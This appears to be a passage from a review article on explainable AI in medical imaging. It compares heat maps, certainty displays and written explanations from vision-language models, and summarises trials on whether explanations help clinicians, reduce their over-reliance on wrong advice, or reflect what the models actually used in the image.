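The radiologists' comments are more revealing than their scores. They found noisy maps distracting. They took red to mean "most important" and considered a classification less justified if the lesion lay under a cooler colour. This rule is risky because a lesion can lose its red just because another area on the same map has a higher value. Like reader A, they were reassured when a map marked the lesion they had already found. They also complained that the maps often marked prostatitis, an inflammation, instead of the lesion. The inflamed area might well have influenced the network, in which case the map was faithful and their complaint was about the network.

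### What surgeons wanted to see

Khan and colleagues asked 47 neurosurgeons about an AI system that outlines anatomy during surgery on pituitary tumours, which lie close to vital arteries and nerves. Each surgeon saw the same still picture with five kinds of added information, in random order, and rated each kind from 1 to 5.

| Added information | Mean satisfaction | "Useful to my goals" |
|---|---|---|
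| Map of how certain the AI is at each point | 4.18 | 3.96 |
| Certainty for each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 | 3.85 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images, as a percentage | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.49 |
| Heat map of important regions | 3.62 | 3.38 |

The two certainty displays scored significantly higher than the rest. The heat map scored lowest, but not significantly lower than the two similarity displays. When the surgeons ranked the five options, they put the heat map second last, above the similar training images. They did not rank it significantly higher than the AI's outlines with no explanation.

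One surgeon objected that the heat map concentrated on the most obvious anatomy and neglected the areas between structures, which are the most dangerous. The objection describes well what a surgeon needs, but it is not evidence about how networks behave, because Khan and colleagues had drawn the maps in image-editing software to illustrate the idea. Another surgeon's complaint applies to real heat maps too: "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident".

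Certainty displays also leave surgeons to decide how much certainty is enough. One surgeon asked whether 75% certainty is enough to drill next to the carotid artery. Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s, but perhaps not if they scored in the 90s. The study measured which displays surgeons preferred, using invented values on a single picture, so it can't show that surgeons would operate more safely with any of them.

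### A reading procedure

The following procedure combines published advice with the results above. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Learn the display before using it on patients. A hospital could put the class, baseline, colour key, scale and grid size on one card, then check that readers can apply it. For example, they should know that two equally red maps don't imply equal probabilities. Readers also need to hear about known faults. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, researchers told six ophthalmologists that some of the highlighted boxes might contain healthy tissue. No comparison group went without the warning, so its effect is unknown. This step is advice.

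2. Read the image without the AI, and write down the finding, its location and how sure you are. Khan and colleagues suggest a button that turns the overlay off so that surgeons can decide first, and Hatherley and colleagues recommend committing to a judgement before seeing the model's. Researchers have used this order in experiments. Ud Din and colleagues describe 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. But everyone followed the same sequence, so the experiment doesn't show that it is better than another. This step is advice too.

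3. Look at the score next, along with the threshold and the model's error rate for similar patients. The X-ray study at three sites gives some reason to put more weight on the score than on the map, but whether readers benefit from seeing the score first remains untested.

4. Open the map and use it to decide where to look again. If it marks a place you haven't examined, turn off the overlay and examine the original image there. Some radiologists in the prostate study said that maps had led them to lesions they had missed. This is their own account, and a map can also send a reader to healthy tissue.

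5. If the map marks the finding you already wrote down, leave your confidence where it was. Durak and colleagues advise confirming the finding independently even when the heat map is correctly placed. The reason for this rule has better support than any other step, because sensible-looking maps often accompany wrong predictions. Whether readers can follow it is another matter, given how reassuring the prostate radiologists found a match.

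6. If the map marks something odd, report it, but don't conclude that the diagnosis is wrong. In a clinician review of 100 PulmoX-Net maps, all from correct predictions, 9 showed visible attention to artefacts. If two explanation methods disagree, Durak and colleagues warn against choosing the one that fits your clinical intuition. They advise consulting the validation data, raising the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and relying on your own judgement in the meantime. This is advice.

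7. Base the diagnosis on evidence that doesn't come from the network, such as another view, an earlier scan or a laboratory test. Keep the reading from step 2 together with the score, the map and the eventual diagnosis. After a few hundred patients, the hospital can count how often readers changed their minds after opening the map, and how often the change was right.

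## Do experts decide better when they see explanations?

To find out how well a hospital's readers would have done with the model's score alone, researchers need a trial with a prediction-only arm, a group that sees the score without an explanation. The hospital's own records don't contain this comparison.

### What a trial has to compare

In the study of 35 neurosurgeons mentioned earlier, Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy in grading brain tumours was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The heat map therefore added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only figure, the whole six-point gain could have been credited to "explainable AI". The heat map led some surgeons to change their grading, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

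Researchers also have to score experts separately on the cases where the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a lung lesion, and gets 80 right. Without explanation maps, experts follow its right answers 85% of the time and its wrong answers 40%. With maps, they follow 92% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Since there are only two answers, an expert who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

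| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (80 cases) | 85%, or 68 cases | 92%, or 73.6 cases |
| Wrong advice overruled (20 cases) | 60%, or 12 cases | 45%, or 9 cases |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 80 | 82.6 |

The maps raise accuracy from 80% to 82.6%, which would count as a benefit in a trial. But the experts catch only 45% of the model's errors instead of 60%, so over-reliance (following the model's advice when it is wrong) has increased. Accuracy rises because the experts agree with the model more often and the model is usually right.

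If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, the maps change accuracy by

$$0.07\,p - 0.15\,(1-p)$$

The experts' accuracy rises only if $p$, the share of cases the model gets right, is above 0.15 ÷ 0.22, or about 68%. At a new hospital where the model is right 60% of the time, the same behaviour would lower the experts' accuracy from 75% to 73.2%.

The same cancelling out happens in real trials. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to look at 18 face photographs and choose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected" for each. The geneticists answered first alone and then with a network's output. Thirteen also saw heat maps and relevance scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. The researchers picked the photographs so that the network was wrong about a third of them.

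| Change in accuracy after seeing the output | Prediction only | Prediction and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Network right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Network wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |

The maps made no significant difference overall, though a trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect. When the network was wrong, geneticists who saw the maps lost more confidence in their answers than those who did not, but accuracy fell by about the same amount in both groups.

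### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence in favour of heat maps comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States checked 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed lung lesions. All participants saw a score from 0 to 100 for each image, with values below 90 suggesting a defect or lesion. One randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map. Participants were not told how accurate the models were.

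The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on normal images and on abnormal ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
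| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). With or without the maps, workers spent about 5 seconds on each board and radiologists about 10 seconds on each X-ray.

Senoner and colleagues expected maps to help people follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. The factory workers did both more often. The radiologists followed correct advice more often but overruled wrong advice less often, as in the worked example. They found no more lesions with the maps, so their whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on X-rays without a lesion rose from about 68% to 77%.

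By the same calculation as before, maps with these effects would still raise the share of correct decisions whenever the model is right more than about 42% of the time. The calculation treats a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally bad, which few radiologists would accept.

The figures for wrong advice also rest on very few images. The published accuracy of the two models implies that one was wrong on 5 of 200 boards and the other on 5 of 50 X-rays. If the model had misread five different X-rays, the radiologists might have overruled it more or less often.

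The factory maps also differed from most of the heat maps discussed so far. They marked where a board deviated from a faultless one, for example where a component was missing, rather than which regions had led a classifier to choose one category over another. An inspector who knows what the board should look like can check the marked spot for a defect at a glance. The result is good evidence for giving inspectors maps of this kind, but weak evidence about whether Grad-CAM would help them. People recruited online, with no factory experience, gained 6.3 points from the same maps, which suggests that using them took little expertise.

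### When the model is systematically wrong

A randomised trial across 13 US states was a harder test of whether explanations protect people from a bad model than five scattered errors. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each case included symptoms, a physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of them also saw image-based explanations.

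Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Explanations reduced this loss by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The true benefit could still be worthwhile, but even the upper end of the interval is well below the 11.3-point loss.

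With the ordinary model, explanations added only 1.5 points, much less than in either of Senoner and colleagues' experiments. Senoner and colleagues suggest that a gain of this size in an earlier experiment, which also included a biased model, was small because people who see biased outputs may come to trust the whole system less.

In two other experiments that Ud Din and colleagues describe, explanations also failed to protect experts from wrong advice. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers reduced their over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. In the other, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe. Even a map that reveals an error may not help if readers don't examine it more closely when the advice is wrong.

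### Boxes or example images

A trial with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation. The physicians read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, with boxes marking the regions behind the advice. Others saw what the researchers classed as a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds by hand to imitate a good system.

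When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were 92.8% accurate, compared with 85.3% for those who saw example images. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with example images. The difference for wrong advice was not significant, but each physician saw only two such cases, so the trial had little power to detect one. The boxes also saved time.

The researchers then measured how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice, and took fast agreement as a sign that they relied on it without checking. Boxes made physicians agree faster whether the advice was right or wrong. But the physicians did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful than the example images, so a questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

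Every prediction in this trial came with an explanation, so the trial cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation. It also cannot show whether explanations caused the very low accuracy when the advice was wrong, because wrong advice alone might have lowered accuracy as much.

### Two trials with dermatologists

Two trials tested explanations that show which regions of an image mattered and why. The network in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* detects features that dermatologists use, such as thick branching lines or black dots at the edge of a lesion. It learned them from 3,611 images that dermatologists had annotated. Its explanation lists the features it detected and outlines where it found them.

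In the first trial, clinicians diagnosed skin lesions alone, then with the network's diagnosis, then with its explanation too. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation, but the last increase was not significant (p = 0.34). The explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the network's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. When the network was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 63.0% of diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In Nicolson and colleagues' small ultrasound trial, explanations also raised confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy.

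*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, which used an improved version of the network. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with the network's predictions and, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same images with both its predictions and its explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), equivalent to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

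Chanda and colleagues give three reasons why the second trial succeeded and the first did not. The dermatologists only had to diagnose the lesions and no longer had to rate their trust and confidence each time. The network was more accurate. Its explanation also showed only the feature predicted with the most confidence, while the earlier version listed every predicted feature, including doubtful ones.

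These reasons are plausible, but the true effects in the two trials may differ little. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1.0 to 2.8 points for the first trial and 0.6 to 5.0 for the second, so a true gain of about two points would fit both. Everyone in the second trial also saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that physicians rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but this does not rule out an effect of practice or of taking more care the second time.

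The second trial also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the network, both with explanations (22.7 points on average, against 16.7 when they agreed) and without (19.6 against 14.2). When the network was wrong, explanations did not significantly change how much they looked around.

### Why the results differ

Heat maps seem to help most when knowing where to look almost answers the question. A missing component is obvious once someone points to the gap. A possible lung lesion still needs interpretation after a map marks it, and a doctor shown a hazy area still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure. The gains shrink in that order, from 7.7 points to 4.7 to 1.5. But the experiments differed in their participants, models and scoring, so the order is only suggestive.

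Expertise has no consistent effect on how much people gain from explanations. Factory workers gained slightly more from maps than people without experience did. In the first dermatology trial, the clinicians most involved in examining skin lesions under magnification gained the most, but the second trial found no link between years of experience and benefit. In the trial with 220 physicians, boxes worked better than example images for radiologists only when the AI expressed low confidence, and for other physicians only when it expressed high confidence. The boxes were more precise when the AI expressed high confidence, so other physicians may use a marked region well only when it is precise, while radiologists may need help only with doubtful cases.

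To reduce over-reliance, engineers are most likely to propose better heat maps. Chanda and colleagues' result gives some support to clearer, more selective explanations. But the radiologists who read mammograms still relied too much on wrong suggestions, even though people had designed the explanations by hand. It is therefore doubtful that more accurate heat maps will eliminate over-reliance, and a neat box around the wrong region may be more persuasive than a messy one.

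Whether an explanation helps probably also depends on the kind of error. Senoner and colleagues mention that dust and changes in lighting can cause wrong predictions in a factory. If a map marks a speck of dust, an inspector can see at once that the board is fine. But a model biased against a type of patient may repeat the same error, and its map may still mark a reasonable part of the chest.

Results also depend on how often the model is wrong, which researchers determine when they select their cases. An explanation that makes people more likely to agree with the model will look helpful in a trial where the model is nearly always right, but harmful in one where it is often wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, included a higher share of model errors than most. Their network had done well in the laboratory but was right on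 only 12 of 21 sets of clinical X-rays of arms and hands.

One study tested 40 radiographers, who take the X-rays, and 54 students. They saw a heat map first and the network's diagnosis afterwards. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, except when the network was wrong or when students looked at X-rays with an abnormality. Trust in the AI fell over the course of the study. Because the diagnosis always came after the heat map, the study could not measure what the map would add for someone who already knew the diagnosis.

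### What the reviews count

Most studies of clinicians and explanations are much smaller than these trials. The 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians automatically got that rating. These are the results of studies that measured an outcome directly:

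| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

More trust is a good result only if the model is trustworthy, so the first row does not show that explanations work. The second row is less encouraging than it looks. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons' improvement as a positive result, although nearly all of it came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Their review also accepted studies that compared explained AI with no AI, so some of the other positive results may also be due to the prediction.

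Only the six studies in the last row address over-reliance directly, and their results differ. The two successful studies changed how clinicians worked with the AI instead of just adding a heat map. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Two studies had negative results. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although some of its outputs were deliberately wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. A fifth study, of orthopaedists, found no effect. In the sixth, which had mixed results, explanations made six clinicians more confident about both right and wrong predictions.

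Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in example-based explanations, such as similar cases and counterfactual images, than in heat maps. Their largest study supports this, since its 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map. But those participants were not medical experts, and the study mainly measured understanding, trust and satisfaction.

The review also omits Senoner and colleagues, both dermatology trials, and the trials with 457 clinicians and with 220 physicians, so its statement that the field has no randomised controlled trials is too strong. Adding these trials would not make the overall evidence much more favourable, since they include both the largest gains and some of the clearest evidence that explanations fail to protect people from wrong advice.

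A broader review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, also found mixed results. It examined 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, explanations or confidence scores made outputs easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, including some of the same studies, some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. The evidence on trust is again weak, because 41 of the 57 studies that measured it relied on clinicians' self-reports.

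### Willingness to adopt

Clinicians may want a system with explanations even if the explanations hardly affect their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten UK radiologists to stage lung cancer, which means judging the size of the tumour and how far the cancer has spread. The radiologists used scans that combine a CT image with a map of where a radioactive sugar collects in the body. Each radiologist staged three patients and could revise each patient's stage after seeing an AI recommendation and again after seeing an explanation.

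The recommendations and explanations were mock-ups based on real radiology reports. The explanations came in three forms: a heat map, a plot of features the AI had supposedly learned, and a decision tree that laid out its reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the explanation made adopting the system no more likely, the median ratings were 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0, all significantly above 3. Six radiologists ranked the heat map first.

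Across all these cases, a radiologist changed the stage only once after seeing an explanation. The explanations may still have been useful, because a radiologist who has staged a patient correctly has no reason to change anything. Some explanations changed how confident the radiologists were, mostly when they disagreed with the AI. But the study provides no evidence that the features that made the system attractive also improved the staging.

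The favourable ratings also call for some caution. Baskerville and colleagues tested whether the explanations were useful by comparing the ratings with 1, the lowest score, so no rating could count against the explanations and even a 2 counted in their favour. The ten radiologists were also all co-authors of the paper.

Evidence from real patient care is scarcer. Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. They describe one in which 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM heat maps for suspected COVID-19 pneumonia and did not change their diagnoses. That study, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID‐19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), supports only limited conclusions about explanations because it aimed to describe physicians' first experiences with the tool during the first wave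 of the pandemic, not to measure what heat maps add to a prediction. Another of the four studies, on narrowing of the arteries in the neck, reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres.

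## Do written explanations do better than heat maps?

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can explain an output in words, such as "a haze in the right lower lobe with blurred edges, which suggests pneumonia". These explanations seem to close the interpretability gap that heat maps leave, but only if they describe how the model used the image.

### How a model writes a reason

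Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, work with a typical design that has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A projector converts these into the form that a language model uses for words. A decoder, which is itself a language model, then writes the text one piece at a time:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid v, q) = \prod_t P(w_t \mid v, q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

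Here $v$ stands for the numbers from the image, $q$ is the question, and $w_t$ is the next piece of text. Each piece is based on the image, the question and the text so far, but how much each of these affects the output depends on what was useful in training. Suppose 60% of the reports that mention pneumonia place it in a lower lobe. A decoder that didn't use $v$ could write "lower lobe" every time and still match the radiologist in 60% of those cases.

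The text is therefore a second output of the model, and it needs explaining as much as the first. The chest X-ray system in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), for example, predicts a finding before explaining it. It averages its feature maps to make the prediction, then passes the finding and the unaveraged maps to a decoder trained on sentences from radiologists' reports. If the metal marker had caused a prediction of pneumonia, such a decoder would probably still describe a haze, because that is how radiologists describe pneumonia.

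With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning step by step before it answers. The answer can then depend on the written steps, but it doesn't have to. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) cites work on text-only models in which the written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its decision.

### A trial with 101 radiologists

The best evidence that written explanations help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, typing their answers instead of choosing from a list. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group of 24 radiologists had no support, and the other three groups saw GPT-4 output in different formats.

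| GPT-4's output | Radiologists | GPT-4 alone correct | Gain over no support, in points (95% CI) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The last column gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with right explanations separately from cases with wrong ones. The "bare" answer often came with a brief rationale, so it is not quite a prediction-only arm. Step-by-step reasons did better than the bare answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2).

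Some of that advantage probably came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step prompting and 15 with the bare answer. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the extra correct answer still helped the radiologists who saw it. If they would have solved that case 30% of the time with wrong advice and 90% of the time with right advice, it would add 60 ÷ 20 = 3 points to the group's accuracy, about 40% of the 7.2-point advantage.

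Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did better (p = 0.016). But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the bare answer, which was not a significant difference. The group given five possible diagnoses did best on these cases, at 95.8%. They note that this analysis also drops the cases where the format of the advice made the most difference. The step-by-step reasons may well raise accuracy by a few points on their own, but the trial can't establish this.

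It is also unclear how the reasons would have helped. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists could check the reasoning and catch GPT-4's mistakes. That would explain why the step-by-step group followed wrong advice far less often than the group given five diagnoses, but not why it followed wrong advice about as often as the group given only the answer. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted it 94.0% of the time, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound (90.8%). They may have recognised the diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument for it.

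There are other reasons for caution. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, and dropout rates may have differed between groups. GPT-4 on its own did better than every group of radiologists, so they would have gained more by copying its answers. The trial used a version from February 2024, which is long out of date. A much more accurate model would leave fewer errors for radiologists to catch, and the best format for its advice might be different.

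### Words against heat maps

Spitzer and colleagues had no heat-map group, but Kayser and colleagues compared written explanations with heat maps. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition. Three radiologists also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong finding.

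Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions across all the X-rays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text was most misleading when it was largely correct, making participants 10.1 points more likely to accept a wrong finding than if they had seen no explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were more accurate with text alone than with the other two kinds of explanation, because text made them readier to agree with the AI.

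Participants nevertheless liked the text best and the heat maps least. They estimated that the model was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although both used the same classifier. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, 39.6 with a heat map and 36.0 with no explanation.

Kayser and colleagues call the combination of text and heat map the most useful. It was 6.3 points better than no explanation when a good explanation came with right advice or a poor explanation came with wrong advice. In the other cases it was 3.9 points worse than no explanation (p = 0.06), and a doctor can't know in advance which kind of case they are looking at.

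In both trials, faulty wording did little to put readers off right advice. Readers' opinions were also a poor guide, since Spitzer and colleagues' groups found the three formats about equally helpful. Text made wrong advice more persuasive in Kayser and colleagues' trial but not in Spitzer and colleagues'. Experience may explain this difference, because Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had practised medicine for 13.6 years on average. The task may also explain it, because accepting a wrong diagnosis meant typing it out in one trial and agreeing that a finding might be present in the other. The texts differed too, since one model wrote nearly 200 words of reasoning and the other wrote short, report-like sentences to fit a finding it had already chosen.

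### Do the words depend on the image?

Neither trial tested whether the text described what the model had used. Anyone who can run the model can test part of this by keeping the question fixed and changing the image, much as a deletion test does for a heat map:

1. Remove the image or replace it with a blank one. The model should report that it has nothing to look at, and the findings should disappear from its explanation.
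2. Swap in another patient's image. If this patient has the same condition, the answer should stay the same, but details such as side and size should change. If the patient doesn't have it, the answer should change too.
3. Alter only the finding, for example by covering the haze or moving it to the other lung, and check that the sentence about the haze changes to match.

Tests of written explanations need to compare what the text claims, not just its wording. When Zafar and colleagues scrambled the patches of medical images, one model's full output almost always changed, which made the model look very sensitive to the image. But its final answer stayed the same 51.8% of the time. The researchers propose measuring the share of sentences about the image whose claims the model still makes when the image is removed.

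Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, ran the first test on 60 questions from the Italian medical exam, chosen because they seemed to require the image. These were the models' accuracies:

| Model | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
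| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, largely because it often declined to answer, which is the right response. All four models sometimes described findings that weren't there. Given a blank image in place of a heart tracing, GPT-5-mini correctly diagnosed a complete heart block and justified the diagnosis with details of the heart's rhythm.

Newer models did this too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about images they had never supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a public set of chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same set, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable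 from the reference ones, so a reader could not have told from the text that the model had no access to the X-rays.

Questioning the model doesn't reveal the problem either, because a model that keeps its diagnosis when challenged may never have used the scan. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model challenged with no new information changed 62.5% of its diagnoses when it had the real image and 51.8% when it had a blank one.

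However, a blank-image test can exaggerate the problem. If the case description and the image both point to the diagnosis, a model may use both and still answer correctly without the image. A better test is to swap in an image that contradicts the expected answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this for 40 questions, choosing new images that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues see the drop as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but GPT-5 still picked the newly correct option about half the time, which it could hardly have done without using the image.

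In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of swap on eight systems, two of them text-only controls. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Gemma-4-26B, a general model, changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the new patient's X-ray called for the opposite answer, and about 22% when it called for the same one. The gap of about 31 points shows that the model's answers followed the finding to some extent, but it still kept nearly half of its correct answers when the swap made them wrong.

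The swaps by Gu and colleagues and by Lotfinia and colleagues tested only the models' answers. *OpenMedReason* (2026) also scored the written reasoning, and its results are more encouraging. When five models were given blank images, their accuracy fell by roughly 25%, but the quality of their reasoning fell by 30% to 51%. Their accounts of the image and how it supported the answer worsened most, and their general medical knowledge worsened least. This means the written reasoning did draw on the image when the models were given a real one.

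A written explanation may describe the image correctly and still not be the reason for the model's answer. To test this, researchers can edit the written reasoning, for example by changing "blurred edge" to "sharp edge", and see whether the answer changes. *Position, Not Provenance* tests medical models this way but warns that a model may change its answer simply because it follows whatever text it is given.

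### Errors of perception

Written reasoning can't make up for a model's misreading of an image. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), physicians checked an early version of GPT-4 with vision and found flawed rationales in 35.5% of its correct answers. The image description was faulty in 27.2% of the correct answers, and the recalled medical knowledge in only 8.9%. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that step-by-step reasoning often made models less accurate on medical images than answering directly. They suggest that the reasoning builds on an uncertain first impression instead of correcting it.

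Perception is still the main weakness of the best models, though they now make far fewer mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on tasks with text and symbols.

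Kelly and colleagues used everyday pictures and built the exam from tasks that at least one model had failed, so the 73% is not an estimate for medical scans. Lotfinia and colleagues compared their systems with radiologists on 200 chest X-ray cases. Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. All eight were open-weight models, so the best commercial ones may do better.

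## What validation should require before explanations are trusted

An explanation can be good enough for a developer but not for a doctor. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* concludes that its explanations can give developers important insights, although feedback from experienced gastroenterologists suggested that they were not fully ready to inform doctors in the clinic. *Joining forces for pathology diagnostics with AI assistance* argues that the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it, in what situation and for what goal, so a team has to settle these before choosing or evaluating a method.

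### What each purpose has to prove

Engineers who audit a model need evidence that their explanations expose faults. To get it, they can plant a known shortcut in the training data, test whether auditors who don't know about it can find it, and measure how often the same auditors report faults in a sound model. Le and colleagues suggest a similar test for prototype networks, in which researchers inject a marker, count how often the prototypes respond to it, and measure accuracy after removing it. Explanations used for auditing don't need a trial with doctors, and some false alarms are acceptable because engineers can check each suspicion by editing images.

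A doctor checking one case needs much stronger evidence, because there is usually no time for follow-up experiments. Studies must already have shown that doctors make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone. If doctors are supposed to use the map to judge whether the prediction is right, the map must also look different for right and wrong predictions.

Patients need a different kind of explanation. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, argue that patients want to know what a prediction means for their health and treatment options, not how the software computed it. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* recommends explaining where the data came from, the risk of bias, the system's performance and its uncertainties, none of which a heat map shows. A suitable test would be to ask patients after the consultation how often the system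 is wrong, what their options are and whether the doctor can overrule it.

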